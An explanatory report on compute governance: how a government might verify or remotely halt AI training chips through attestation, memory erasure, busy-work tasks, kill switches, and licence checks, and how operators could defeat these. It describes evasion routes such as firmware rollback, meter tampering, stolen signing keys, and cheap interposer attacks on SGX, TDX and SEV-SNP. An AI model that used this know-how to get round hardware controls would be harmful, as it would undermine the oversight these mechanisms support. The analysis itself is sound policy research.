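SAGE avoids network delays by running the verifier on the same machine as the GPU, inside a protected area of an Intel processor called an SGX enclave. A foreign government would then have to trust an enclave on a server the operator owns, and would normally rely on Intel's keys to identify it. Monfared and colleagues list SGX among the technologies that have been repeatedly broken. In the 2022 preprint, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues allowed for an attacker with physical access to the server, but not one who attacks the chip itself. The 2023 version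 covers only remote attackers who change software, and also assumes that the GPU's firmware can be trusted. SAGE therefore suits a customer worried about malware on a rented machine better than a government that distrusts the machine's owner.

Moving the verifier outside the building would not solve the problem, because internet delays vary by far more than 0.2 milliseconds. A longer checksum would make the delay from the extra instruction easier to detect, since the instruction slowed the chip by 0.7%, which adds up to about 100 milliseconds over 14 seconds. But a longer test also gives a helper more time. A chip that is 10% faster would finish a 14-second test more than a second early, leaving plenty of time to pass messages between racks. An operator who raised the tested chip's clock speed by 1% could hide the extra instruction without a helper.

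### Filling the memory

SAGE's checksum covers about half a megabyte, while the A100s in the tests had 40 GB of memory, so even a genuine result doesn't show what the rest contains. Proofs of secure erasure, which Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010, overwrite the whole memory. The verifier sends enough random data to fill it and demands proof that the device holds all of that data. Because random data cannot be compressed, the device has no room to keep anything else.

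*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives Perito and Tsudik's definition of secure memory erasure. At some step of every successful run, the verifier and the device must each hold a variable with the same value, as large as all of the device's writable memory. In the simplest protocol, the verifier sends random data to fill that memory, and the device sends it back. To save traffic, the device can instead return a short checksum of the data, computed with a key that the verifier sends last. The key comes last because a device that already had it could compute the checksum as the data arrived, without storing the data.

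*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports the first tests on real devices, covering seven protocols on three small internet-connected devices. All the existing protocols appeared feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds. AI chips have far more memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so filling the 10,000 chips in the prohibited training run would take 800 TB of data. Sending that over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take about 18 hours. The verifier can generate the data from a short secret seed instead of storing it, but it has to send every bit. If it sent the seed instead, the chip could keep only the seed and regenerate the data when asked.

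The erasure achieves too little to justify eighteen hours. The definition requires all writable memory to be full, and the chips hold only part of it. If each of the 1,250 servers has another 2 TB of ordinary memory, filling it would take more than two further days, and filling the disks would take even longer. A server can also store the verifier's random data in its own memory instead of on the chips. The data for eight chips takes up only 640 GB, so most of the server's memory stays free and the chips' contents are not erased.

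The verifier can detect this trick by asking for a checksum that requires reading all the data quickly. An H100 reads its own memory at roughly 3 TB per second, but data from the server's memory reaches it at only about 60 GB per second. Reading 80 GB takes around 25 milliseconds from the GPU's memory and more than a second from the server's, a difference large enough to measure over the internet. Monfared and colleagues propose a test that uses access speed in this way to tell whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

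A GPU could keep its data and still pass an erasure test if a second GPU computed the proof for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) explains that this kind of help trivially defeats ordinary erasure protocols, so most designers assume that the device is isolated. The paper presents three protocols and proves them secure even when outside conspirators help the device. This is progress in theory, but the work is aimed at low-end devices. A verifier hundreds of kilometres away probably could not use timing to exclude a helper in the next rack, since the helper is much closer to the chip than the verifier is.

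Even a perfect erasure of the chips would not undo the violation. Developers save copies of a model during training because hardware fails and a GPU's main memory loses its contents whenever the power goes off. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, which fits on a single disk. After an erasure, the company would lose the work since the last saved copy, reload the model and continue, and anyone who had already copied the model to another site would lose nothing.

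Erasure is more useful when the operator cooperates. Two countries that want to run an agreed program on a shared machine could first clear anything left in its memory, without relying only on the manufacturer's assurances. They could also disconnect the machine from other computers that might help it fake the erasure.

### Keeping the chips busy

The verifier can also use the same limits by giving the chips so much of its own work that they have no capacity left for anything else. Monfared and colleagues study whether such tasks can reveal how a GPU is being used when neither the GPU nor its host machine can be trusted. They combine the memory test with three types of task.

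One test is a proof of work, the type of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The chip must find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number below a target. No method is much better than guessing, so if each guess succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p guesses on average. The verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. Because success is random, the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as its average, and the verifier has to average many rounds. After 400 rounds the uncertainty is still about 5%, so an operator who diverts 5% of a chip's time would be hard to distinguish from an honest one with bad luck.

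Another task is a series of steps that each need the previous step's result, such as repeatedly squaring a large number. Extra chips cannot speed this up, so a correct answer shows that some processor worked on it without much interruption.

The task closest to AI training is multiplying large tables of numbers, which uses the same specialised circuits. Multiplying two tables with 100,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or around two seconds at an H100's peak speed. At two bytes per number, the two tables and their product fill 60 GB. The time is much more predictable than for a puzzle, but checking the answer takes more computation. The chip can return the full 20 GB product or a short hash of it, but to check a hash the verifier has to do the same multiplication. The verifier can reduce this work by checking a random sample. With 100 trusted chips of its own, it could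 recompute 1% of the answers from 10,000 chips. If the operator faked 500 answers, the chance of catching at least one would be above 99%.

Monfared and colleagues report that changes in solving time and memory access can reveal meaningful patterns of use. They describe the measurements as rough indicators rather than proofs, and say they did not aim to enforce compliance. They also argue that the multiplication task is hard to offload to ordinary processors, small GPUs or remote clouds. This is plausible, but an operator with many H100s has more capable hardware to offload it to.

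How much the tasks restrict the operator depends on how much time they take up. If they occupy 10% of the day at random moments, the operator can pause training for each one, answer correctly and lose little more than 10% of the output. To prevent training altogether, the verifier would have to keep every chip busy all the time. At 700 watts per chip, the 10,000 chips would draw 7 megawatts, and the operator would have to pay for the electricity and keep accepting the tasks. A company already breaking the rules would ignore the tasks. The government would notice the missing answers, but the training would continue.

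An operator that wanted to show it had stopped might accept the tasks. Running them for a month would use about 5 gigawatt-hours, which costs roughly $400,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is wasteful, but small compared with the price of the chips. Switching the chips off would be cheaper, but the operator could not prove over a network that it had done so.

### Why inactivity is harder to prove

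A verifier can check the answer a chip returns after doing a task, but an idle chip produces nothing to check, so the verifier has to trust the operator's claim that it is idle. The best substitute is to show that the chip was fully busy with something harmless. But this shows only that hardware somewhere did the work, and the government needs to know that no other hardware was available for the prohibited run.

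Suppose the company declares 10,000 chips but owns 12,000. The verifier sends enough work to occupy 10,000 chips, and every answer is correct and on time. The company still has 2,000 chips for training. They can be any of the 12,000, because a timed answer without a trusted key does not identify the chip that produced it. If the company secretly buys chips that are twice as fast, 5,000 of them could do all the work and leave every declared chip free.

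These tests therefore show only the minimum computing power that the operator has, but proving inactivity requires knowing the maximum. Sending more work can raise the minimum, and sending it to all known chips at once stops them from answering for one another. But the operator decides which machines reply, so the verifier cannot determine the maximum from the replies. That requires outside evidence, such as sales records, measurements of the site's power supply, or confirmation from inspectors that the hardware is off.

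## Stopping a chip from a distance

Suppose a whistleblower has now given the government convincing evidence against the company with 10,000 chips. The government wants to stop the training run but still can't enter the building. Its remote options range from closing an account to refusing a licence that the chips need to run. Each works only if the chip or its owner depends on something that the government or the chipmaker can withhold.

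### The measures in order of force

| Measure | What the chip must depend on | How fast it works | Whether the verifier can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending accounts and support | A cloud provider's account, or the maker's repairs and future deliveries | Minutes for a cloud account, years for chips the operator owns | Yes |
| Withholding updates | New firmware or drivers | Months to years | Yes |
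| Revoking certificates | Customers or other machines that check the certificate | Hours to days | Yes, by reinstating the certificate |
| Slowing the chip | A built-in speed limit | At once if a message triggers it, otherwise when a licence expires | Yes |
| Sending a kill command | A connection that the operator leaves open, and a built-in ability to obey | Seconds | Only if the command does no permanent damage |
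| Refusing to renew a licence | A built-in licence check | When the current licence runs out | Yes, by issuing a new licence |

The first three can be used against chips already in operation. The other three need functions that the chip maker has to build in, and for data-centre AI chips these functions exist only as designs.

Cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari rates this as deployable today. But a banned customer can move to a provider in another country, and a suspension does not affect chips that the operator owns. For those, the maker can only stop repairs and future deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* describes how NVIDIA reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia after the United States restricted renting chips to Chinese companies.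 Banks then held back about $500 million in credit from one Singapore cloud company. The halt seriously threatened a company that planned to expand, but it did not affect chips that were already running.

Withholding updates is a fairly weak measure, because a chip keeps running its current firmware for as long as that suits the operator. The chip also keeps its old security flaws, including any that would help the operator get round other controls, so a verifier usually wants the operator to accept updates. The measure would be much stronger on chips with the security module that CNAS has sketched, which would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. Withholding an update would then have the same effect as refusing a licence.

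A chip with a revoked certificate fails attestation but computes as fast as before. Revocation hurts an operator whose customers require a passing check, such as a cloud provider that rents out chips in confidential-computing mode. It would not hurt a company training its own model in its own data center in this way, because that company has no such customers.

Slowing the chip affects the training run directly. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100. The company could still start the machines, test them and load a new licence, so an honest owner who had missed a renewal would lose time but no equipment.

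### Waiting for the chips to wear out

If the maker stops supplying repairs and spare parts, the cluster will shrink as chips fail. Published failure rates suggest that this takes years, though most of them measure interruptions to training rather than permanent chip failures.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, or about 246. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), so if each problem had destroyed a different chip, the loss would have been roughly 10% of the chips per year. Many of the problems did not destroy a chip. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

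*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and that faults in the GPUs' memory, circuits and sensors caused about 32% of them. With eight GPUs per server, this comes to about 3.3% of GPUs a year if we again count every fault as a dead chip. At the high end, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. At the low end, a US supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year.

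| Basis for the estimate | Loss per year | Chips left of 10,000 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| GPU replacements at a US supercomputing centre | 0.45% | 9,870 |
| Job on about 32,000 GPUs, published 2026 | 3.3% | 9,040 |
| Llama 3 training, published 2024 | 10% | 7,290 |
| IBM's lower rate, 2% per month | 22% | 4,830 |
| IBM's higher rate, 5% per month | 46% | 1,580 |

An annual loss of 3–10% seems most plausible. IBM's figures cover hardware failures in general, and an operator can buy many of the other parts elsewhere or take them from broken servers. The chips would probably be obsolete before they wore out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The losses hardly matter for a run already under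 way, since even at 10% a year, a 30-day run would lose fewer than 100 of its 10,000 chips.

### Kill commands and dead man's switches

A kill command has to reach the chip through cables and servers that the operator controls. The operator can disconnect the building from the internet, because training doesn't need a connection once the code and data are on site. An operator who has to stay online to serve customers can let customer requests through and block everything else. Adding a radio receiver to the chip wouldn't help much, because a metal enclosure blocks radio signals. In his 2025 design for an embedded off-switch, Petrie concludes that no "off" signal can reliably reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

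A kill command could still work against an operator who stays connected and doesn't expect it, such as a buyer who does not know that his chips were smuggled. The company in the example has had plenty of warning, because its government has already turned the inspectors away.

A dead man's switch halts a chip unless it receives a new licence before a countdown ends. The verifier can stop the chip by withholding the licence, and an operator who disconnects the chip also prevents it from receiving a new one. Suppose the chips need a new licence every three days, and the company disconnects them on Monday morning just after a renewal. The licence requirement would stop training by Thursday morning, whereas a kill command sent on Monday afternoon would never arrive and training could continue for months.

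The government can also be confident on Thursday that the run has stopped, without receiving a reply, provided the company has not defeated the licence check. No message-based test can provide that confidence if the operator is uncooperative. A dead man's switch also works on undeclared chips, as long as the maker built it in, because the verifier can withhold a chip's licence without knowing where the chip is.

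Licences can also give operators a reason to share evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing new licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips were used within the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a milder version, in which chips periodically send certificates of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time.

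### Offline licences in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out to design the simplest licence check that a chipmaker could deliver quickly. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles per second would use up in about six and a half days. He counts cycles rather than arithmetic operations because every AI chip can count cycles and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been running.

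The check works as follows:

1. The chip starts up and confirms that the maker signed its firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before, and allow a sensible number of cycles (a negative number, for example, fails). Its signature must also match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
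3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip records the licence's serial number before it does any work. Otherwise, an operator could run the chip for six days, cut the power and load the same licence again. But an honest operator loses the rest of the allowance whenever the power fails.

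The design needs three features, each of which prevents an easy way of cheating. Without firmware verification, the operator could load firmware that has no licence check. Without rollback protection, the operator could load an older version that the maker signed before the check existed. Rollback protection works only if someone raises the chip's version counter when installing the new firmware, and Petrie wants the chip to confirm by attestation that the counter has been raised. If a later version turns out to have a flaw, any chip whose counter still accepts that version remains open to attack.

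The third feature is non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents when the power is off) that the operator cannot easily rewrite. If the record of used licences were stored in ordinary flash memory, the operator could copy it, run the chip, restore the old copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests using spare fuses on the chip, which the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence lasts six and a half days and burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years, and every restart would burn another.

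A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a new request containing random data each time it needs permission, and accept only a licence that answers that request. This avoids the limit on the number of licences, but every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

Offline licensing still requires regular contact, though not a live connection. The operator of a disconnected data centre could collect the chips' identity numbers and apply for licences by email. For connected sites, Petrie proposes that the regulator sign the licences and the chip maker distribute them through its existing servers, so the regulator would need little infrastructure of its own.

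An operator who expects a dispute might hoard licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when attestation shows that the chip has used its old ones. Without that rule, a company with ten unused weekly licences per chip could keep training for more than two months after the regulator stopped issuing them.

### Thousands of independent locks

The firmware design has one check, so one successful attack on it unlocks the chip. Petrie's 2025 design for an embedded off-switch replaces that single check with thousands of security blocks, each of which needs its own permission.

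When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. To get a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects these numbers and sends them, probably through its owner, to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for each number. The block then checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the licence matches the number it has just generated. If both are correct, the block adds to its allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuitry it controls.

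Because each request contains a new random number, an old licence is useless and the block needs no record of past licences. The chip holds a public key but no secret that an attacker could extract.

Signature checking takes up most of a block's roughly 40,000 transistors, while the random number generator uses only about 70. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. But if all the blocks were identical, a flaw in their shared design could compromise them all. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types, some with different cryptography and some with none.

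The random numbers do not identify the chip that produced them, so a company with 10,000 approved chips could submit requests from 10,000 smuggled ones and pass the licences on to them. Its approved chips would then stop, so the scheme would still limit the total amount of computing, but the authority would not control which chips did it. Each chip could sign its requests with an identity key, but the operator might extract that key.

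Licensing each block separately also requires many signatures. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second. The requests from a chip also add up to roughly 10 kB of outgoing data. Petrie expects this to worry operators of disconnected data centres because it could be used to leak secrets.

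### What exists so far

Petrie's two papers describe designs and report no tests on a working chip. In 2024 he estimated that developers could build a proof of concept for the firmware version in three months and a more robust version in six. Ansari's April 2026 survey classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", its category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart expect operating licences to need chips hardened during manufacturing, and warn that versions able to resist an adversary may be difficult to design.

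Some of the components already exist. The H100 verifies its firmware and blocks older versions, and engineers have built compact signature-checking circuits for other purposes. Intel sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers with a licence. Petrie also cites the cryptocurrency mining limits that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, which he thinks were probably harder to implement than his firmware because they had to recognise what the chip was computing. Given these examples, a maker could probably get an offline licence to work for willing customers, but they provide little evidence about whether it would withstand an operator who opens the server and attacks the hardware.

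No US law requires any of this. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

### How long a licence should last

The licence length determines how much computing an operator can do after the authority has decided to stop it. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. In just under three days, they pass 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in one treaty proposal. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes about seven hours.

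| Licence length | Operations by 10,000 H100s | Operations by 100,000 H100s | Licences per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | about 1,250 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 365 |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | about 122 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 52 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 12 |

These figures assume that the authority refuses renewal immediately after issuing a licence and that the run starts from zero. A run that has already reached 8 × 10^23 operations would need another 14 hours on 10,000 chips to pass the limit. An operator can also use its chips more efficiently. If 10,000 chips somehow ran at full peak speed, a run starting from zero would pass the limit in 28 hours.

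Shorter licences reduce only the delay between the decision to stop the chips and the moment they stop, and don't help the authority find the violation. If a whistleblower comes forward after two months, the company will already have received about 20 three-day licences for every chip.

Short licences also make outages more dangerous. If a storm cuts a compliant data centre's connection for two days, chips with one-day licences stop. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough (several days, for example) to restore contact by other means, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. A power cut is worse for the embedded blocks, because they restart with no allowance. If the network is down as well, the chips cannot run until someone restores contact.

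The authority could let operators hold a licence in reserve for such cases, but dishonest operators would have the same protection. A two-day reserve that keeps a data centre running through a storm would also let a company that has just broken the rules continue training for two days.

Rare renewal failures could also disrupt training. If one renewal in 10,000 failed for a technical reason, a cluster of 100,000 chips with seven-hour licences would lose about ten chips at each renewal. Meta notes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that a single GPU failure may force a restart of the entire training job. The operator would need to renew early enough to retry, which again means holding some reserve.

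A licence of one to three days looks like a workable compromise for a site with 10,000 chips. It limits computing after a refusal to about 10^24 operations and leaves some time to repair a connection. For 100,000 chips, no licence length does both. The parties to an agreement would have to either accept several times 10^24 operations after a refusal, or set up duplicate links and a round-the-clock issuing service to make seven-hour licences tolerable. The owner of such a large site could probably afford the links. The authority would also need to know which chips belong to large sites, since an operator could spread 100,000 chips over ten buildings and ask for the longer licences.

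Existing chips might not support licences this short. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last about ten months with three-day licences but only 29 days with seven-hour licences. A firmware version would therefore need either long licences or the method that uses a random request each time.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a budget counted in operations in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). If each of 100,000 chips had a budget of 10^19 operations, together they could do 10^24 before needing new permission. A busy chip would use up its budget in about seven hours, but a chip that was idle most of the day would take much longer. This would make outages less of a problem for light users but would not change much for a company in the middle of a large training run.

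### The keys that sign the licences

An operator who steals the authority's private key can forge unlimited licences that the chips will accept as genuine. With the firmware design, the maker could respond with an update that contains a new public key, but the operator would have good reason to refuse it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it on a finished chip. Petrie suggests using separate keys for different batches, which would limit the damage from a stolen key to one batch.

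If the key were destroyed, no one could issue another licence, and every chip that needed one would stop once its allowance ran out. The maker could restore chips with the firmware design by signing new firmware, but chips with the embedded design would be permanently useless. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, inside devices built to protect keys, though each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

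Requiring several signatures reduces both risks. Suppose five regulators each hold a key, and a licence is valid if any three of them sign it. A thief must then steal three keys, and an attacker who wants to shut down the chips must destroy three. If each key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance of three being stolen in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. In practice the risks are not independent, because the regulators might all buy the same flawed equipment.

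Requiring all five signatures would protect even better against theft, but losing any one key would stop the chips. If each key had a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, that would happen in about 5% of years. Any one regulator could also stop every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes licences that need approval from all or most of a defined group of governments.

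The choice matters most when an authority wrongly refuses a licence. It might confuse two companies, act on false evidence or use the licences as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. Because the chips stop by default, it can also do harm by failing to act. A hospital and a weather service that rent chips from the same provider as a violator would be cut off too. A majority rule prevents one hostile or careless regulator from causing this harm alone. It does not protect a country that most other signatories oppose, which is one reason such schemes face political objections.

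No one has settled what should happen when a signatory does not answer. Ansari lists this among the open questions about shared control and notes that designs for distributing the power to disable chips remain conceptual. If silence counted as consent, an operator could gain approval by attacking the regulators' communications. If it counted as refusal, a cyberattack on several regulators could stop every licensed chip in the world within days.

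The designers of the licence check could also misuse it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if one bloc of countries designed the processor that enforces the rules, it could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict another bloc's chips. They therefore favour a joint design or a detailed international review for that processor. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argues that hard-coded controls with a single point of failure are always a bad idea (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Splitting the signing key among several parties answers part of this objection, but a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures would still be a single point of failure.

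With the firmware design, the maker's signing key is another weak point. Someone who steals it, or an employee who can misuse it, could sign firmware that has no licence check. The five regulators would then lose control of every chip that loads that firmware, even if they had protected their own keys perfectly.

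## When remote controls hold and when the operator defeats them

Suppose the 10,000 chips in the prohibited training run do have a built-in licence check, and the government has stopped issuing licences. The company still has the building, the servers and the chips, so it can disconnect the chips, refuse updates, restore old firmware, open and tamper with the devices, or move the run to chips that never had a licence check. Designers have proposed defences against all of these moves except the last, but the company could attack some part of each defence.

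### Disconnected chips and old firmware

If chips need an expiring permission to run, such as an offline licence, an operator who unplugs a cable can use them only until the permission runs out. After that, the operator has to attack the chip itself, and the meter that tracks the remaining allowance is an obvious target. In his 2024 firmware design, Petrie lists several ways this part could fail: someone may tamper with the meter's signals so that it undercounts, a program may avoid the moments when the chip compares the meter with the allowance, or the halt may not work. He suggests taking several readings and comparing them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering different quantities, such as energy and memory transfers, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. A mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence, or the operator could keep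 trying, but an honest owner with a faulty meter would face the same penalty.

An operator whose firmware has a useful flaw can keep the flaw by refusing updates. The defence is rollback protection, which makes a chip reject any firmware version lower than its version counter. Suppose version 8 has a flaw that lets an operator skip the licence check, and version 9 fixes it. A chip whose counter stands at 8 or lower will still accept version 8, because the maker signed it. Petrie recommends testing each version thoroughly before release and, if a flaw still turns up, telling owners to update and raise the counter. The operator in this example will ignore that instruction. Refusing licences to chips still on version 8 wouldn't help, because those chips can skip the licence check. The security module that CNAS sketched would force owners to install the fix, as long as the module had no such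 flaw itself.

The evidence that a chip has updated can also be false. AMD ties a processor's signing key to its firmware version to prevent a processor with old firmware from passing as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that on the first processors with this scheme, someone running code on outdated firmware could extract the root secret behind those keys using software alone.

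### Tamper response

A verifier who cannot send anyone to check for broken seals needs hardware that reacts automatically to physical interference, which is called a tamper response. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with a mesh that senses any attempt to open them, sensors that track the enclosure's electrical properties, and radio waves that reflect differently after a breach. After detecting an intrusion, the device can erase the key it needs to start up, as some commercial security modules already do. It can also blow fuses or delete calibration data, and under the most drastic proposals it would physically destroy the silicon.

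Most of these sensors need electricity, and the company controls the supply. A battery inside the enclosure would help, but it would have to work during shipping and storage too. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a method that does not need continuous power. The device computes its key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure, so if someone cuts the enclosure open while the power is off, the device can no longer produce the right key.

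False alarms are a problem for honest operators. If each enclosure had a 1% chance per year of triggering without any tampering, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a chip, the losses would be more than twice those implied by the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate. Erasing a key that the maker can restore would be much cheaper, but it requires a restoration procedure, which an operator who had tampered with a chip could try to abuse by claiming a false alarm.

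Nobody knows how well any of this would work on an AI chip. Much of the research that O'Gara and colleagues review concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to let the resulting heat out without letting tools in, and sealing it also keeps out the technicians who repair faulty parts. An attacker may also target the protected chip's connections to other components instead of the chip itself. Designers respond by pairing the components so that each works only with parts it has been paired with, but that makes ordinary repairs harder still.

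Ansari compares three options for the control. A single "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect physically, but one successful attack on it would defeat the control. It would also handle all data going in and out of the AI chip, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. Petrie's thousands of embedded locks avoid a single weak point, but they are spread across the chip's surface without a sealed enclosure. Reusing the H100's existing performance counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. He favours the counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers and the sealed processor for international verification.

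### Why the cost per chip matters

With enough money, somebody can probably break almost any chip. But a large training run needs thousands of unlocked chips, so the important figure is the average cost of unlocking each one. That depends mainly on how much of the work the operator has to repeat for every chip.

One hypothetical attack exploits a firmware flaw that all the chips share. Finding the flaw costs $5 million, and using it costs $20 per chip. A second hypothetical attack is a laboratory procedure that costs $1 million to develop and then requires $50,000 of skilled work per chip.

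| | Shared firmware flaw | Laboratory work on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of unlocking 1 chip | $5.0 million | $1.05 million |
| Cost of unlocking 10,000 chips | $5.2 million | $501 million |
| Average per chip, for 10,000 chips | $520 | $50,100 |

The laboratory procedure is cheaper for up to about 80 chips but nearly a hundred times as expensive for 10,000. A researcher's success with a single chip is therefore weak evidence that the same can be done across a whole data centre, unless we know how much of the work must be repeated for each chip.

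A cost of $50,100 per chip would deter a smuggler if the chips sell for, say, $30,000. It might not deter the billion-dollar secret project that Petrie has in mind, which could buy 10,000 chips for $300 million and still afford the laboratory work. Time could be the bigger obstacle. If one team needs a day per chip, ten teams need almost three years to unlock 10,000. If the procedure also ruins 30% of the chips, the project needs about 14,300 to end up with 10,000. With only 2,000 chips unlocked instead of 10,000, a 30-day training run takes at least 150 days.

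Petrie's embedded locks would also make the attacker repeat the work within each chip, and every edit risks damaging nearby circuits. The real risk per edit is unknown, but if a chip had 10,000 blocks and the attacker had to make 5,000 edits, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, fewer than 1% of the chips would survive.

This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat the locks one at a time, which would not be true if they all shared a flaw. An attacker might also find a computing path that bypasses every lock, so Petrie wants designers to audit the layout and make sure several locks guard every path.

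Petrie would mix several variants to guard against a shared flaw, and one of them uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the licensing authority has a copy. A valid licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper may have seen half of the secret, which leaves on average about 25 of the next 50 bits unknown. With a one-second delay per attempt, guessing them would take roughly a year. But the authority holds a file of the secrets for every block on every chip, and anyone who copies that file can unlock them all.

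The most attractive targets are therefore whatever the chips have in common, including the maker's signing key, the regulator's key, any secret stored in every chip, and any flaw in shared firmware. Giving each chip its own secret helps only if the secrets are hard to extract. The attack on AMD's processors needs only software, so an attacker can easily repeat it on each processor even if every one has a different root secret.

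O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip, so that finding one flaw unlocks only a fraction of them. They also note that a maker can fix known flaws in each new generation, so attackers must start again. Chips from the older generation remain unlocked but gradually become less useful for frontier training.

None of this affects chips that were built without a lock. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls in hardware, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the controls between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, an operator can use older chips, whatever defences the new ones have. O'Gara and colleagues therefore particularly value controls that makers can add to existing chips. But such controls have to run in firmware,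 where a single flaw can unlock the whole fleet.

### The attestation breaks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks targeted protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors rather than AI chips. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. These protections matter for AI chips because a GPU in confidential-computing mode works with a protected area on the server's main processor.

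In all three attacks, the researchers placed a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. Anyone who can open the server can do this, but a remote hacker cannot. KU Leuven, the university of some of the Battering RAM researchers, mentions data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the parts for WireTap are easy to buy second-hand. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build their equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

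| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Secrecy of protected memory; on SGX the attacker could also change its contents |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel attestation keys, even on fully updated machines, and of signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

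Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, a price at which a verifier could hope that only a few laboratories would try. At $1,000, the equipment costs far less than one AI chip.

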